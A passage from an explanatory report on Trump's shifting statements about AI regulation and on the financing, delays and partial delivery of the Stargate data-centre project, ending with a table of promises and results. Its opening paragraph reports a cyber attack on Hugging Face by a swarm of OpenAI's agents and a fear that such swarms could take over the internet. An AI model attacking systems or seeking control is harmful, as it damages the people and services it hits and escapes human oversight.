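That September several heads of AI companies asked for more government oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the 12th calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyber attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. Altman, who had stood beside Trump at the Stargate launch, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for government help with international coordination.

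On 13 September, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation, but said he worried about losing the lead over China and that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day, he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", as Boak reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

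Also on 14 September, Trump phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage. He told Huang over the loudspeaker that robots would not take over and that the whole thing was a "hoax". The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the call in *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏* (2026).

These statements are hard to reconcile with his actions. Three months earlier he had asked companies to submit their models for review because of what they might do to computer networks. In the same social media post he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that an AI company can do harm. He seems to have objected mainly to standing rules and to have preferred making the decisions himself.

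By November he had softened. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails", as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He offered to work with Democrats on safeguards, provided the safeguards did not leave the United States a distant second to China. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), said it was unclear how far he would go. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed on 19 November that he did not want an international body to set the guardrails.

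## Did Trump bring Stargate about, and has it delivered?

Trump's orders applied to federal agencies, but Stargate depended on what private companies could finance and build. Son told Trump that the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election, but the project had begun well before the vote.

### The project before the election

The earlier Stargate was a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to launch in 2028 as part of a $100 billion project, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). The technology news site The Information revealed the plan in March 2024. Altman took the name from a 1990s science-fiction film because one of OpenAI's early designs looked like the film's ring-shaped portal.

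The venture that Trump announced had different funders but also arose because OpenAI wanted more computing than Microsoft would supply. In June 2024 the two companies agreed to run some of OpenAI's work in Oracle's data centres. *Elon Musk fumes as Trump's Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman* (Meyer, 2025) describes Stargate as essentially building on that deal. Altman spent half a year pitching the idea to possible backers. It took shape in mid-2024, when he was in "a lot of Zoom meetings" with Ellison and Son, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article that EnergyNow (2025) republished.

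Work at Abilene also started that summer. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, announced a campus there in June 2024 without naming a tenant, and four months later it had $4 billion for the first phase in a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary, Bisnow reported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024 in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle had discussed the site with Elon Musk before Altman became involved, but Musk chose Memphis for the data centre of his AI company, xAI.

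The Washington Post reported on 24 January 2025 that OpenAI and its partners had worked on the deal for months before Trump won. Two weeks later, Kang and Metz reported in the New York Times article *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that the partners had timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office. They also reported that Altman told Trump in a 25-minute phone call, days before the inauguration, that the industry would reach AGI during his term and that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal. But Son said at the White House that they did not sign until 20 January.

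Altman had good reasons to give Trump the credit. The Information reported that at the end of 2024 he was short of computing power and fighting a legal challenge from Musk, who had become close to the incoming president. Appearing beside Trump could at least help him in the dispute with Musk.

Son's remark may still be true of SoftBank's own decision, since the election could have affected the size or timing of his pledge. But the election cannot explain why OpenAI wanted the data centres, or why Crusoe was already building them. Nover's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* quotes Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the event was mostly about "branding it with the White House imprimatur".

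### What the government contributed

In January 2025 the government contributed publicity and a promise to make it easier to build power stations. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that local utilities could not supply the 1.2 gigawatts the Abilene campus would require, so Crusoe built a gas plant on the site, which Texas's deregulated electricity market allowed. The campus therefore did not need the government's promise. Gas plants have since been planned for at least two other Stargate sites.

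Trump's trade policy may also have slowed the project. In August 2025 Bloomberg listed it among the causes of delay, along with uncertain markets and the valuation of AI hardware.

The government's largest contribution came later, in Ohio. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus in Pike County, partly on land the Energy Department controls at a former uranium-enrichment plant. A 9.2-gigawatt gas plant is expected to support the campus, and Techstrong IT reported that the US government would own it and Japan would finance it under a trade agreement. SB Energy, SoftBank's data-centre and power-plant developer, plans to build a $33 billion power plant for the campus and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). If these plans go ahead, Trump will have a much better claim to credit for the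 Ohio campus than for the project he announced.

### Did the partners have the money?

Within hours of the White House event, Musk, who was then advising Trump, wrote on his social network X that the investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". He did not name his source, and SoftBank declined to comment. Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited Musk to visit the first site. He added that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies.

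Reporters asked Trump about Musk's claim in the Oval Office on 23 January. Trump replied, "I don't know if they do", but insisted that the partners were putting up the money and that "the government is not putting up anything". He called them "very rich people" and added, "so I hope they do". He said the criticism did not bother him, because Musk "hates one of the people in the deal".

Musk competed with OpenAI and had an obvious interest in damaging the venture. But Altman gave no figure for SoftBank's money, and the Texas building site proved little about it, since Crusoe and its investors had been paying for construction.

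According to the first reported figures, published by The Information the same day, OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and own 40 per cent of the venture, while Oracle and MGX would each put in $7 billion. That adds up to $52 billion, just over half of the first $100 billion and about a tenth of the full $500 billion. The partners would look to other investors and lenders for the rest.

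Even the $52 billion was less certain than it appeared. OpenAI was losing money and depended on investors, including SoftBank. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* reports that SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as well as backing Stargate, and had to borrow and sell assets to do so. Some of OpenAI's $19 billion could therefore also have come from SoftBank.

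### What became of the joint venture

Five months after the announcement, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate had not formed yet. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not secured any deals because SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over terms. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, the venture had cut its near-term aim to one small data centre by the end of the year, possibly in Ohio. On 7 August Bloomberg reported that the project had not started and had raised none of the $500 billion.

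Meanwhile, OpenAI was making deals without the venture. That July it announced an agreement with Oracle, without SoftBank, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American sites. OpenAI would pay more than $30 billion a year for the capacity, starting within three years.

On 23 September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites: two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and an unnamed part of the Midwest. These sites, Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave brought the plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). The companies expected to have the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts committed by the end of the year. Constellation Research also wrote that Abilene could deliver 5.5 gigawatts, which is far too high.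 The site had at most two working buildings at the time, with about 0.2 gigawatts between them.

The partners missed the end-of-year target. One obstacle was a disagreement over the site in Milam County, Texas, which OpenAI wanted to build itself and SoftBank wanted to develop and own. OpenAI's negotiators went to Japan several times in September and October to talk to Son. In January 2026 the two companies each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which would build and operate the campus to OpenAI's design, Tom's Hardware reported. By comparison, each had reportedly committed $19 billion to Stargate a year earlier.

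In February 2026 The Information reported, citing three people involved, that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It then went back to Oracle and SoftBank for a separate deal with each. All three companies declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*.

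Two months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* quotes OpenAI as now calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". A company called Stargate LLC exists in Delaware, but nothing in these reports suggests that it ever received the $52 billion. Trump had called Stargate "a new American company", but OpenAI now uses the name for data centres that other companies build, own and lease to it.

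OpenAI disputes that this amounts to failure. It wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) that financing and partnerships "may evolve" and that capacity is what matters. It also said that it had promised in January 2025 to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and had already passed that figure. The argument has some merit, since someone who needs computing has little reason to care who owns the building. But the promise at the White House was $500 billion, and Son and Altman did not mention gigawatts there. Also, "secured" means that OpenAI has contracts for the capacity, and only about 0.3 gigawatts of it was running in April 2026.

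OpenAI also dropped or paused some projects. It had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjoining land for two buildings and a power plant, Newsday reported. In April 2026, OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold until regulation and energy costs improved, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the only thing that had changed was OpenAI's financing. Microsoft also took over the lease at a Stargate site in Norway.

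### The Ohio campus

The Pike County lease is by far the largest Stargate deal. OpenAI (2026) announced on 17 August that it would rent about 8 gigawatts there from SB Energy for 20 years. The 8 gigawatts are "IT capacity", the power available to the computers (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*, 2026). The 10-gigawatt figure that some reports give for the campus refers to the new power generation.

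Accounts of Nvidia's guarantee differ too. In July, Nvidia was reportedly considering guaranteeing a $250 billion loan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Under the narrower final deal, Nvidia will support borrowing for the land, power and building shells of the first 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, about half the campus. It has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. Free Press Journal puts the first phase at around 5 gigawatts of power, which probably includes cooling and other equipment.

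Nvidia will cover part of the loss if the finished buildings are worth less than an agreed amount, a guarantee that makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and the campus will use only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is taking on financial risk to help one of its customers expand, which suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay rent was not enough for lenders.

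The lease adds a great deal to Stargate's planned capacity, but none of it is operating yet. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 gigawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032, three years after Trump's term ends. It will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, and the work still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

### What was running by November 2026

Abilene is the clear success. Crusoe built the campus's first two buildings in about a year, faster than any others the research firm Cleanview had measured. OpenAI said in April that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model there. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (0.62 gigawatts) of capacity.

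Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings were running by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts. It based that date on the pace of earlier construction, without confirmation from Oracle, and it has overestimated running capacity before. In mid-April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, including cooling. Oracle then disclosed that only 200 megawatts of computing was operational, and Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 gigawatts.

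None of the other six American sites was running in April. Epoch AI expected five of them to be complete in late 2028 and gave no date for the sixth, in Lordstown, Ohio, which had banned future data centres. Together with Abilene, the six would need more than 9 gigawatts of power, including cooling, about as much as New York City uses at its peak. The later sites are taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

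The best available guide to spending is Epoch AI's estimate that the working part of Abilene cost $31.2 billion. That is about 6 per cent of the $500 billion, after nearly half of the four years had passed. The estimate leaves out spending on unfinished sites, so the true total is higher. It works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. At that rate the Ohio campus alone would cost about $300 billion, so the companies could eventually spend $500 billion under the Stargate name, though probably not by January 2029.

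Trump's promise of 100,000 jobs "almost immediately" has fared worst. When Crusoe finished the frame of the eighth building in Abilene in November 2025, it thanked 7,000 electricians and other tradespeople, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). Many came from elsewhere in the country because Abilene could not supply enough workers. Crusoe promised local officials only 357 full-time jobs once construction ended. Other sites also employ builders, but even the Ohio campus, which is several times larger, is expected to create only 35,000 construction jobs over six years.

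| | Promise | Result at the latest date available |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 billion "immediately" and $500 billion by January 2029 | About $31 billion for the working part of Abilene (Epoch AI's estimate, November 2026), excluding unfinished sites |
| Capacity | 10 gigawatts secured by 2029, as OpenAI later described its promise | More than 10 gigawatts secured by April 2026; 0.62 gigawatts delivered by September, and an estimated 0.82 running by November |
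| Abilene | 10 buildings, growing to 20 | Eight buildings for OpenAI, six of them confirmed as delivered; two more planned next door for Microsoft |
| Construction jobs | Part of "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately" | About 7,000 workers at Abilene in 2025; 35,000 jobs expected in Ohio by 2032 |
| Permanent jobs | Part of the same 100,000 | 357 promised at Abilene; 2,500 expected in Ohio |
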